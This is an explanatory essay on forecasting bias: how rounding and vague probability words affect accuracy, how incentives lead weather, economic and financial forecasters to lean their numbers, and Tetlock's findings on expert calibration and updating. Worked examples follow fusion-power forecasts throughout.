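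Rounding the superforecasters' estimates to seven equal bins reduced their accuracy mostly near the ends of the scale. Their scores worsened by a median of 32.2% in the two outermost bins and 1.0% in the middle bin. The official US scale of 2015 also has seven terms, but its outermost terms cover only chances of 5% or less and 95% or more. With that scale, the superforecasters' median loss of accuracy on a question was 1.7%, compared with 10.2% with seven equal bins.

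For the whole group, rounding the most extreme forecasts sometimes helped, improving the median Brier score in the outermost bins by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Overconfidence would explain this. If a forecaster says 0% for events that happen 10% of the time, rounding her answer to the bin's midpoint of 7% brings it closer to the actual frequency.

People who could choose their own numbers mostly chose round ones. Multiples of ten made up 49% of all forecasts, and other multiples of five made up a further 25%. Even so, the numbers held more information than the official vocabularies could express. For each question, the researchers found the smallest number of bins that caused no detectable loss of information. The average was 6.1, but 42% of the questions needed more than seven. In the same analysis for individuals, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins. People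 who had received an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, needed more bins than others did, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

The forecasts had an average horizon of only 76 days. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding reduced accuracy by similar amounts at the shorter and longer horizons within their data, but that is weak evidence about a forecast for 2040. The table suggests that rounding reduces accuracy least when the original numbers carry little information, as the untrained forecasters' numbers did. If long-range forecasts are even less informative, rounding them may reduce accuracy even less.

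### Neutral and one-sided rounding

Friedman and colleagues did the rounding themselves, and they did it neutrally. Its expected cost follows from the rule that a shift of *d* away from the true chance adds *d*² to the Brier score. Suppose the true chances fall evenly across a bin of width *w*, and let *x* be the distance of each one above the lower edge. A forecaster who always reports the midpoint shifts each chance by *w*/2 − *x*, and the average cost is

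(1/*w*) ∫₀ʷ (*w*/2 − *x*)² d*x* = *w*²/12.

A forecaster who always reports the upper edge shifts each chance by *w* − *x*, and the average cost is

(1/*w*) ∫₀ʷ (*w* − *x*)² d*x* = *w*²/3.

One-sided rounding adds four times as much to the expected score as neutral rounding. Its average shift of *w*/2, where *w* is the bin width, contributes *w*²/4, and scatter around that average contributes the other *w*²/12. With bins ten points wide (*w* = 0.1), neutral rounding adds 0.0008 and one-sided rounding adds 0.0033, of which 0.0025 is bias.

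Averaging removes random scatter but not a consistent shift in one direction. Suppose many engineers' private estimates for the fusion question are spread evenly between 30% and 60%, with an average of 45%. If they report the midpoints of ten-point bins, their answers are 35%, 45% and 55% in equal numbers, and the average is still 45%. If they all round up, their answers are 40%, 50% and 60%, and the average is 50%.

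Few people would round 31% up to 40%, but a forecaster who rounds to the nearest ten might also round up numbers just below halfway, so that anything from 33% upwards becomes 40%. If the true chances are evenly spread, this habit raises her forecasts by two points on average. It worsens her average score by 0.0012, only 0.0004 more than neutral rounding does, so it would be very hard to notice in her scores.

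Rounding can also move an average only so far. When people choose between the two nearest multiples of ten, they can add at most five points to the average. A lean of 15 points would need bins 30 points wide. Rounding can't fully explain the gap between Ana, who says 30% for fusion, and Ben, who says 60%. Even if Ana always rounds down to a multiple of ten and Ben always rounds up, her private figure is below 40% and his is above 50%.

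The tournament losses were larger than the formula for neutral rounding predicts. With two bins, *w* is 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.021, or 14% of the average score of 0.153, but the measured mean loss was 31%. With three bins, the formula gives 6%, and the measured loss was 12%. The losses were larger mainly because the forecasts were not evenly spread. About 19% of them were exactly 0 or 100%, and rounding to the midpoint moves these forecasts by half a bin, the largest shift it can produce. If an event given 0% has no chance of happening, moving the forecast to 25% adds 0.0625 to the expected score, three times the formula's average loss. Easy questions also raise the mean percentage loss, as they do for the superforecasters.

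In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis disputes the idea that ordinary forecasters lose no accuracy by rounding to the nearest ten percentage points. Studies found no statistically significant loss for them, but he thinks the loss was too small to detect. The formula supports this explanation. For one person forecasting events with chances near 50%, the average penalty of 0.0008 would reach twice its standard error only after about 4,800 independent events. Lewis suggests keeping the exact number and stating how firm it is, for example by saying 12% and adding that five more hours of work would probably move it by six points.

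Rounding is also an imperfect way to measure how much information a set of forecasts contains. niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, points out that heavy rounding pushes everything toward 50%, which improves forecasts that are worse than chance. Bins of equal width also treat 96% and 99.99999% as nearly the same, although the second implies only one failure in ten million. niplav prefers to convert the probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), add random noise and see how quickly the scores worsen. The choice of method matters most for unlikely technologies, because people might prepare for a technology with a 1% chance but not for one with a 0.01% chance.

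### Small shifts in a chain of steps

Forecasters often break a distant event into steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities. A fusion plant that sells electricity by 2040 might need a reactor that produces more power than it consumes, materials that survive inside it, a supply of fuel, a licence and enough money. Forecasters have to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Five steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 59%, while five at 80% give 33%.

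Suppose Ana and Ben both privately put every step at 85%, which gives a product of 44%. If Ben rounds each step up to 90% and Ana rounds each one down to 80%, they will publish 59% and 33%. This gap of 26 points is almost as large as the one between their actual forecasts, although each of them moved each step by only five points. If 44% is correct, Ben's rounding adds 0.022 to his expected Brier score, nearly nine times what a five-point shift in a single forecast would add.

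Neutral rounding causes much less error in a chain because it raises the probabilities of some steps and lowers those of others. If the true probabilities of the five steps vary independently and are spread evenly between 80% and 90%, a forecaster who writes 85% for each step will typically get a product that is off by about three percentage points.

Low probabilities are especially sensitive to rounding because a small change in percentage points can be a large change in proportion. In Lewis's example, a forecaster rounds the chance of a famine from 12% to 10%. This lowers the estimate by a sixth, and any later calculation that multiplies by the rounded figure will also be a sixth too low.

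The direction reverses when any one of several routes would be enough. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. At 20% each, it is 67%. A forecaster who wants fusion to arrive could therefore raise the overall probability by slightly increasing the estimate for each route or by thinking of more routes.

### Vague words and ranges

Vague words allow much larger shifts than rounding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman and colleagues, the report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", while Kennedy took it as favourable odds. We can't tell from this case whether optimism influenced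 Kennedy's reading or he just understood the phrase differently.

Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested whether using words also makes it easier for people to bias their own judgements. In an experiment set in accounting, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion, participants' verbal assessments were more biased than their numerical ones, yet people saw the verbal ones as easier to justify. Piercey argues that someone who has called an outcome "somewhat possible" can redefine the phrase if things go badly, and that the new meaning is related enough to the old one that the change doesn't look like a retreat. His 2006 dissertation, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?*, reported the same difference in auditors' risk assessments, but it is not an independent replication.

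In Piercey's comparison, words allowed more bias than numbers did, which fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. A vague phrase makes a preferred conclusion easier to defend because the forecaster can adjust its meaning later, whereas someone who wrote 40% cannot claim to have meant 70%. But the comparison doesn't show that anyone rounded a number toward a preferred answer.

Readers can also be biased in how they interpret a range. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of numerical ranges presented without any indication of which values were more likely. Given such a range of 20 to 60% for fusion, Ana could imagine that the truth is probably near 20% and Ben that it is probably near 60%. The studies found that people's motivations and worldviews affected how they imagined the values to be distributed. Differences in numeracy and reasoning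 ability did not explain the effect, and it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

The role of wishes in causing the difference is less certain. Dieckmann and colleagues call it motivated reasoning, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* describes the same result as an influence of prior beliefs about climate change or US gun laws. Those beliefs could have produced it without wishful thinking.

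Prior beliefs are also associated with how people read verbal probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for chances of at least 90%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews a study by Budescu and colleagues in which the typical reader took the phrase to mean about 65 to 75%. Readings varied widely, and the differences were associated with readers' existing beliefs about climate change.

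*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared probabilities expressed in words, numbers or both in an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official meanings better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Someone scoring an old prediction that fusion was "very likely" has only the words, so they have to choose a number, and their own expectations could influence that choice.

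### Round numbers in surveys

Surveys that ask the public for probabilities also collect many round numbers. In *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100%, with smaller clusters at multiples of five and ten. Some of these answers are exact rather than rounded. About 24% of respondents were certain that they would visit a dentist within a year, which is reasonable for anyone who goes regularly.

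Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied answers given between 2002 and 2014 to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. About half of respondents rounded less near 0 and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. Among numbers ending in five, respondents preferred 25 and 75. Each person's rounding habits were fairly stable from one wave to the next, though they differed between topics such as health and personal finance.

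When a person's rounding habits are stable, an analyst can use them to estimate how much rounding may have changed a particular answer. Giustinelli and colleagues inferred each person's habits from their other answers and replaced every number with a range. A person who always answers in tens and now says 40% might have had anything from 35 to 45% in mind, assuming she rounds to the nearest ten. If she may have rounded toward an answer she prefers, the range has to run from 30 to 50%.

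An answer of 50% may not be an estimate at all. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (*Measuring risk perceptions*, 2012) suspected that people often write 50% when they don't know, especially if they have little education or are uncomfortable with numbers. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or meant that they didn't know the chances. In a later study of response formats (*Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 2018), they still described "I don't know" as only a possible explanation for the heavy use of 50%. People who answer by moving a slider are less likely to answer 50% than people who write down a number. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have sometimes avoided 50%.

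If some people do use 50% this way, their ignorance can look like wishful thinking. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date. In a survey of 100 people, 80 say 10% and the other 20 say 50% because they have no idea. The average is 18%, which is eight points too high even though wishful thinking played no part. If the chance were 90% and the other 80 people said so, the same 20 answers would pull the average down to 82%. Someone who studied only unlikely technologies would conclude that the public is biased toward expecting them.

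### How to test for motivated rounding

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, tested whether people round their own numerical forecasts toward the answer they prefer. In the tournament data, the researchers did the rounding, and their analysis included no measure of which outcome each forecaster wanted. The card experiments could not have shown much about such rounding because the odds in their decks were usually round numbers already.

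One experiment on climate change used a design that comes fairly close. *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action* reports that participants estimated the average change in a graph, which was labelled as global temperature for some and given a neutral label for others. Under the temperature label, more liberal participants gave slightly higher estimates, with a correlation of 0.19 that just missed statistical significance. Under the neutral label, the correlation was 0.02. The difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, and participants were estimating a quantity rather than a probability.

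A direct test would put the same questions to people with opposed preferences and compare the round numbers they choose. Suppose a researcher tells 200 engineers that 35 of 100 similar energy projects met their deadlines, and that she will pick one of the 100 at random. She assigns each engineer by coin toss to win $100 either if the chosen project met its deadline or if it missed. She then asks each engineer for the probability that the project met its deadline, and accepts only multiples of 10%.

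The exact answer is 35%, so an engineer has to choose between 30% and 40%. If preferences affect the rounding, the engineers who win if the project met its deadline should choose 40% more often than the other group; otherwise, both groups should choose it about equally often. With 100 engineers in each group, the experiment would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if 60% of one group and 40% of the other chose the higher number.

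Many people learned at school to round halves up, so the researcher should ask half of each group for the probability that the project missed its deadline. The school rule then turns 65% into 70%, which implies a 30% chance of success, and its effect cancels across the two wordings. She should also let a further sample answer to the nearest percentage point. If the two sides differ by as much in that sample, the money has changed what they believe or are willing to say, and rounding is not the cause.

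Questions about real technologies would be a harder test because nobody can supply the exact answer. The researcher could ask people who want fusion and people who don't for an exact figure, and later for a round one to publish. Most forecasts already on record lack the exact figure, so a sceptic's 30% and an enthusiast's 40% could be honest roundings of different beliefs.

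## Professional forecasters who gain from leaning one way

A forecaster who earns money or attention by giving a particular answer may publish a number she doesn't believe. Private beliefs leave no record, so researchers infer the difference from published forecasts, their outcomes and what forecasters have admitted about their methods. Rain forecasts provide one of the largest sets of evidence, because anyone can check them within days.

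### Rain forecasts

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, with the weather at 42 places over 14 months. Each forecast gave the chance of daytime precipitation up to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but precipitation occurred only 18.0% of the time. Between April and September the gap was 8.6 percentage points.

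The same-day bias came mainly from low probabilities. The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of same-day rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

The company also avoided 50%. Eight days ahead, it gave a 50% chance 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the company did this on purpose, because it believed people would take 50% to mean that it didn't know. It rained only about 22% of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was much more likely than usual. *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes a magazine article saying that the company rounded 50% up to 60% or down to 40%. A reader's comment on Econlib (2014) quotes a book by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that commercial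 forecasters flipped a coin to decide whether to round up or down.

If the true chance is 50%, choosing between 40% and 60% by coin flip leaves the average forecast unbiased and adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. But coin flips can't explain why 60% was more than three times as common as 40% in forecasts made eight days ahead. Computers produced these long-range forecasts with little human editing, and the forecasts had almost no skill. Whatever the nine-day forecast was, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, so a forecast of 60% was at least 28 points too high.

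Silver attributed the excess of rain forecasts to viewers' reactions. In a magazine article excerpted in Curry (2012), *The weatherman is not a moron*, Silver wrote that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but don't mind unexpected sunshine. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the channel's forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

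Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose to understand the company's methods, suggested a different cause. The human forecasters edited descriptions rather than probabilities, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, and a program adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to match. Any chance of precipitation up to 29% counted as dry, and the program seemed to treat all dry probabilities as nearly the same.

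A simple calculation favours the software explanation. Suppose viewers' annoyance grows with the squared gap between forecast and outcome, but they mind the gap four times as much when it rains. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and publishes *r* can then expect annoyance of

4*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²,

which is lowest when *r* = 4*p*/(1 + 3*p*). When she believes 5.5% she should publish 19%, which is close to what The Weather Channel did. But she should also publish 60% when she believes 27%, and the company's near-term forecasts of 60% were about right. Annoyance could still be part of the cause if viewers complain only when it rains after a forecast that sounded dry.

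The bias toward rain was also much smaller in the later study, which covered 12.8 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. In the warmer months, The Weather Channel's one-day-ahead forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.4 in the earlier data. Across all horizons, it slightly understated the chance of rain. The National Weather Service, a government agency, understated it more, by 3.2 points in the cooler months and 4.5 in the warmer ones. However, Bickel and colleagues counted a missing probability as 0%, and the agency usually left out forecasts of 10% as well, so treating missing values as 0% may account for some of this understatement.

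Forecasters can also mislead people by leaving out their uncertainty. In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. Judging by the agency's past errors, there was about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but it emphasised only the 49-foot prediction. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. According to the excerpts Curry published, the forecasters later said they had feared losing the public's confidence if they conveyed any uncertainty.

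### Publicity and reputation

Economic forecasters often compete to be right when everyone else is wrong. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who share the same information and whose pay depends on accuracy and publicity. In the model, publicity goes to whoever predicts the exact result, and those who tie share it.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that next year's economic growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 5% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If they care only about accuracy, they should all predict 2%. Suppose instead that they care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who turn out to be right. If all 100 predict 2%, each has a 40% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. Anyone who switches to 4% has a 5% chance of getting all of it, which is an expected share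 more than twelve times as large. Forecasters keep switching until 40 predict 2%, 25 predict 1%, 25 predict 3%, 5 predict 0% and 5 predict 4%. Sixty of them now publish a number other than their best estimate, although the average forecast is still 2%.

To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. The type of firm explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the average, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. Publicity therefore seems to have spread the forecasts out without pushing them in one direction. This evidence is indirect,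 since independent forecasters may also have used less common methods or trusted their methods more.

Forecasts that stood out were less accurate. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average forecast over the whole period. In a separate 1996 study of interest-rate forecasts, Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that when a forecaster went 10 hundredths of a percentage point above the previous month's average, his error rose by 5.6 to 7.9 hundredths. Either overconfidence or a desire for attention could explain this.

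In 1990, Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer, but he could not tell whether this was unconscious wishful thinking or a deliberate response to incentives. Laster and colleagues found no similar pattern in growth forecasts, though they could not identify which firms gained more from growth than others. They also suggest that journalists may keep calling a forecaster who is always gloomy or always cheerful, whether or not her forecasts are right. That would give her a reason to lean the same way every year.

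*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in one model. Reputation and contests can push the same forecaster in opposite directions. Suppose Ben's clients expect commercial fusion in 2052, while his private evidence points to 2040. If the two deserve equal weight, his honest forecast is 2046. Clients who trust it will infer that his evidence pointed to 2040, and will later judge how well informed he was by how close 2040 came to the truth. But Ben expects the truth to be nearer 2046, so he wants them to think his evidence pointed there. He therefore publishes 2049, halfway between 2046 and the clients' 2052.

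Clients who know about this habit will correct for it. That gives Ben a reason to shade his forecast further, and precise forecasts stop being credible. In theory, forecasters then resort to vague statements such as "earlier than most people expect", which are unbiased but less informative. In a contest where only the closest forecast wins, Ben should instead publish a date before 2046, where he has fewer rivals.

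In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but some of their behaviour didn't fit the standard theory.

### Careers in finance

Stock analysts forecast company earnings, and their employers may want good news about companies that are also clients. *Analyzing the analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) compared American analysts' forecasts with their later job moves between 1983 and 2000. More accurate analysts were more likely to make a favourable move, such as joining a high-status brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the average forecast also did better. When an analyst's employer had underwritten a company's shares, accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered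 more. The same was true during the stock market boom at the end of the period.

These results show that employers rewarded optimism, but the analysts may not have exaggerated to get the reward. Suppose every analyst is honest, and half expect high earnings while half expect low ones. If brokerages promote only the optimistic half, the most prominent forecasts will still be too high.

*Career concerns of banking analysts* provides better evidence that analysts respond to incentives, because it compares forecasts by the same people for different banks. It found that analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic for banks that might one day employ them, but not for banks unlikely to hire them. The direction may have changed during the year because a low final forecast is easier for a bank to beat. Analysts who showed this pattern more strongly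 were also more likely to move to a bank with a higher reputation.

Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts also bias forecasts to please company managers, who can give them better access to private information. The pattern appeared whether or not the analyst's employer did investment banking.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the average, after allowing for accuracy. An incentive like this favours the prevailing view, which could be optimistic or pessimistic.

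Other analysts gain from making predictable errors. *Analyst forecast consistency* reports that analysts deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more consistent, even if this makes the forecasts less accurate. An investor can easily correct forecasts that are always five cents too low. Analysts with consistent errors were less likely to be demoted and more likely to be nominated as "All Star" analysts.

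### When a biased number is the best one to publish

A forecaster may also lean because one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a power company asks Ben to name one year when it should expect fusion, so that it can build enough other plants to last until then. Ben thinks fusion is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2080. Each year that fusion arrives after the year he names costs the company four times as much as each year that it arrives early.

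Moving the date one year later saves four units if fusion has still not arrived, and costs one unit if it has. More generally, let *a* be the cost of each year that fusion is later than the published date *r*, *b* the cost of each year that it is earlier, and *F*(*r*) the chance that it arrives by *r*. The expected cost is lowest when

*a*[1 − *F*(*r*)] = *bF*(*r*), so *F*(*r*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

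With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, Ben should publish 2070, the date by which he thinks fusion has an 80% chance of arriving. If an early arrival were four times as costly as a late one, as it might be for someone investing in a gas plant, he should publish the 20th percentile, 2040, which is 30 years earlier even though his belief is the same.

In Grand Forks, water above the predicted level cost far more than unneeded sandbags would have. If the possible crests followed a normal curve centred on the Weather Service's forecast of 49 feet, a 35% chance of passing 52 feet implies a standard deviation of about 7.8 feet. If each foot of underprediction cost four times as much as each foot of overprediction, the forecast with the lowest expected cost would have been about 55.6 feet, slightly above the actual crest.

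This argument applies when a forecaster publishes a single quantity rather than a probability. A probability lets each reader allow for the harm she would suffer from each kind of error. If missing a storm would do her four times as much harm as a false alarm, she should act whenever the chance of a storm is above 20%. If the forecaster has already raised the probability to be safe, she will be allowing for that harm a second time.

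Even people who have the same beliefs and consider early and late errors equally bad can honestly publish different dates. Someone who wants to minimise the expected squared error should publish the mean, and someone who wants to minimise the expected absolute error should publish the median. If Ana thinks fusion has a small chance of taking centuries, her mean could be decades later than her median.

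When a forecaster loses more from errors in one direction than in the other, it is hard to tell whether a bias in their forecasts is irrational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that standard tests of rationality can be unreliable even when this difference is slight. They proposed testing rationality while allowing for a range of possible losses from each kind of error.

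Suppose an economist's growth forecasts are too high 80% of the time. If the harm to her from an error grows in proportion to its size, she may be acting as though forecasting too low were four times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount. Her forecasts should then be too high 80% of the time whatever she knew when she made them. The four-to-one ratio can therefore explain her record if the share is 80% after both good and bad years. If the share is 95% after good years and 65% after bad ones, no fixed ratio can explain it, and she has failed to make full use of what she knew about the previous year.

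The test needs many outcomes and an assumption about how losses grow with the size of the error. It can't help with a single forecast of when fusion will arrive, because some ratio of the loss from predicting too early to the loss from predicting too late would justify almost any date within the forecaster's range.

### Forecasts of new technology

Incentives can push the dates in technology forecasts earlier or later. A start-up looking for investors gains from forecasting an early date, while a supplier that faces penalties for late delivery gains from forecasting a later one. A company whose product the technology would replace may want its customers to expect a long wait. Fundraisers need a date close enough to attract money, but may prefer one far enough away that donors can't check the forecast before the next appeal.

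People who warn about a dangerous technology have a good reason to emphasise early dates if preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too soon. They may also exaggerate to get attention. But a warning that sounds extreme can make them less credible, and fear of losing credibility led the Red River forecasters to play down a risk.

An incentive alone does not show that a forecast is biased, or even which way it is likely to lean. If Ben works for a fusion company and publishes a forecast of fusion by 2040, he may be exaggerating for investors, or he may have joined because he already expected fusion by then. He may also be giving the early end of a range whose middle is 2055. Asking him for the whole range would help to check the last possibility. To look for exaggeration, an auditor could compare what he tells investors with what he writes in internal plans, where an early date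 gains him less. An auditor who skips this comparison and adds five years to correct for an assumed lean will introduce a five-year bias if the forecast was honest.

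## Tetlock's calibration findings and later forecasting tournaments

Political commentators often make forecasts that nobody scores. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent about twenty years comparing experts' forecasts of world politics with what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers made the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues rounded. In both projects, people gave probabilities before anyone knew the outcome, so researchers could measure the direction of their errors as well as the size.

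### Experts against chance and simple rules

Tetlock's first study collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a summary on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange website. The experts included professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxism to support for free markets. They forecast one to five years ahead, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later article.

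Most questions offered three possible futures: the status quo, a change in one direction or a change in the other. For example, an expert might divide 100% between a country becoming more democratic, staying much the same and becoming less democratic. Random guessing would in effect give each future 33%. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the average forecaster barely did better than that. Experts did better than undergraduates, but only about as well as professionals forecasting outside their own fields.

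The experts did worse than good statistical models. Collins, in the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, writes that even simple rules predicting that the recent past would continue beat the experts, and that more sophisticated models beat them by far more. LeCompte is a little more favourable, reporting that people beat or tied some of the rules.

Forecasters also gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and experts did this more than people outside the field. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance of improvement, and extreme pessimists the chance of deterioration.

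Questions with three answers make it possible to separate these errors. Suppose things improve 25% of the time, stay the same 50% and get worse 25% over a long series of questions. The table compares invented forecasters, each of whom gives the same probabilities on every question. The score is Brier's original one, which adds the squared gaps for all three outcomes.

| Forecaster | Better | Same | Worse | Expected score |
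|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.720 |
| Pessimist | 15% | 35% | 50% | 0.720 |
| Average of the two | 32.5% | 35% | 32.5% | 0.659 |
| Chimp | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| Someone who knows the frequencies | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.625 |

Optimists and pessimists both forecast less accurately than Tetlock's "chimp", a baseline that assigns equal probability to every outcome. Averaging their forecasts cancels out their disagreement about whether things will improve, but not their shared tendency to expect too much change. An analyst who saw only the average would find the bias toward change but not the opposing ideological biases.

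Wishful thinking can't easily explain the pessimists' errors. Someone who overestimates the chance of war presumably doesn't want one, but she may have spent years publicly warning about it. Her errors would then fit the view she has defended, and the optimist's may too. Tetlock's results are therefore better evidence that experts' forecasts are biased toward their existing views than that they are biased toward what the experts want.

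### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their beliefs did. He placed them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, two types named by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Moderates also did better than extremists on the left or the right. Hedgehogs did worse partly because of directional bias, as they overpredicted change more than foxes did.

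Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own specialities were notably weak. LeCompte suggests that their errors grew as they extended a rigid theory further into the future, and that experts who knew more became less flexible. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning may explain why, since someone who knows more facts can build a better case for the answer she already favours. But Tetlock could not assign people to be foxes or hedgehogs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their accuracy.

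Some of the hedgehogs' boldest forecasts did come true. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, credits hedgehogs with foreseeing civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But they also predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations. Someone who predicts a crisis every year will be right in the year it comes, and people may remember only that forecast.

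Experts who appeared more often in the media were more overconfident, possibly because journalists prefer confident experts. Hedgehogs could reply that they exaggerate to get attention, much as publicity seems to push some economists away from the average forecast. But LeCompte reports that wanting to influence an audience was unrelated to being a hedgehog or to accuracy.

When experts imagined a scenario in detail, they judged it more likely, especially if it involved change. They often gave the various ways an event could happen a higher combined probability than the event itself. The effect was larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, and limited evidence suggests that imagining scenarios made foxes' forecasts less accurate. An engineer who imagines several detailed routes to commercial fusion may overestimate its chances in the same way.

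### What experts did after they were wrong

Tetlock also compared how much experts revised their beliefs with the revision required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. After a forecast failed, hedgehogs made 19% of the required revision on average and foxes made 59%. After a success, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%.

Suppose Ben is 80% confident in a theory that gives a test reactor a 90% chance of meeting its deadline, while a rival theory gives it 60%. If the reactor misses the deadline, Ben's confidence in his theory should fall to 50% under Bayes' theorem, because a miss was four times as likely under the rival theory. It would fall only to 74% if he updated like the average hedgehog, and to 62% if he updated like the average fox. If the reactor meets the deadline, his confidence should rise to about 86%.

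Ben's beliefs imply an 84% chance that the reactor will meet its deadline. If he updated fully, his confidence would not change on average, because the likely small rise would balance the unlikely large fall. If he updates at the hedgehogs' rates, his confidence rises by an average of about three percentage points per test. At the foxes' rates, it rises by less than a tenth of a point, because foxes discount good and bad news almost equally. Updating too little would slow a forecaster's learning, but updating unevenly would make her more and more confident in her theory even if the evidence did not support it.

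Experts had several ways to explain away a failed forecast. LeCompte lists seven: the forecast had not been fairly tested, an unlikely shock had intervened, the event had almost happened, only the timing was off, politics is unpredictable, it was the right mistake to make, or it was bad luck. Any of these can be true. If an expert says an event almost happened, an auditor can check whether she also admits that some of her successes almost failed. Experts often denied their rivals the same excuse.

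The timing defence matters most for forecasts of technology. *Dow 36,000*, published in 1999, predicted that the Dow Jones share index would reach that level within about five years. It did so in 2021, too late for an investor who needed the money in 2004. If a forecaster's dates are wrong only because timing is hard to predict, events should happen early about as often as late, so her dates are biased if events nearly always happen late.

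Experts also remembered their own past forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate. An auditor therefore needs forecasts that people wrote down at the time.

### Adjusting the scores for caution

Forecasters can reasonably defend some errors as "the right mistake". For example, they might exaggerate the chance of war because failing to warn of a war does more harm than a false alarm. Tetlock therefore rescored the experts in ways that could favour hedgehogs. His value adjustments gave different weights to overprediction and underprediction. His probability adjustments changed how much a hit or a miss counted at different points on the probability scale.

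Suppose 14% of a series of crises lead to war. Fay, a fox, gives each crisis a 14% chance of war, and Hal, a hedgehog, gives each a 40% chance. Fay's average Brier score is 0.120 and Hal's is 0.188, where lower is better. Now suppose an auditor multiplies the squared error by four whenever a war breaks out. Fay's average becomes 0.431 and Hal's becomes 0.339. Hal's score is better than Fay's at any multiplier above about 2.3. If Hal really cared four times as much about missed wars, 40% would be almost exactly the best number for him to give.

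LeCompte reports that no logical correction eliminated the hedgehogs' deficit in Tetlock's data. One likely reason is that hedgehogs erred in both directions. Scoring false alarms of war leniently helps a pessimist like Hal, but not an optimist who overestimated the chance of peace. Even if an adjustment had closed the gap, it would not have proved that hedgehogs were being cautious, because an auditor who can choose the multiplier afterwards can excuse a wide range of biases.

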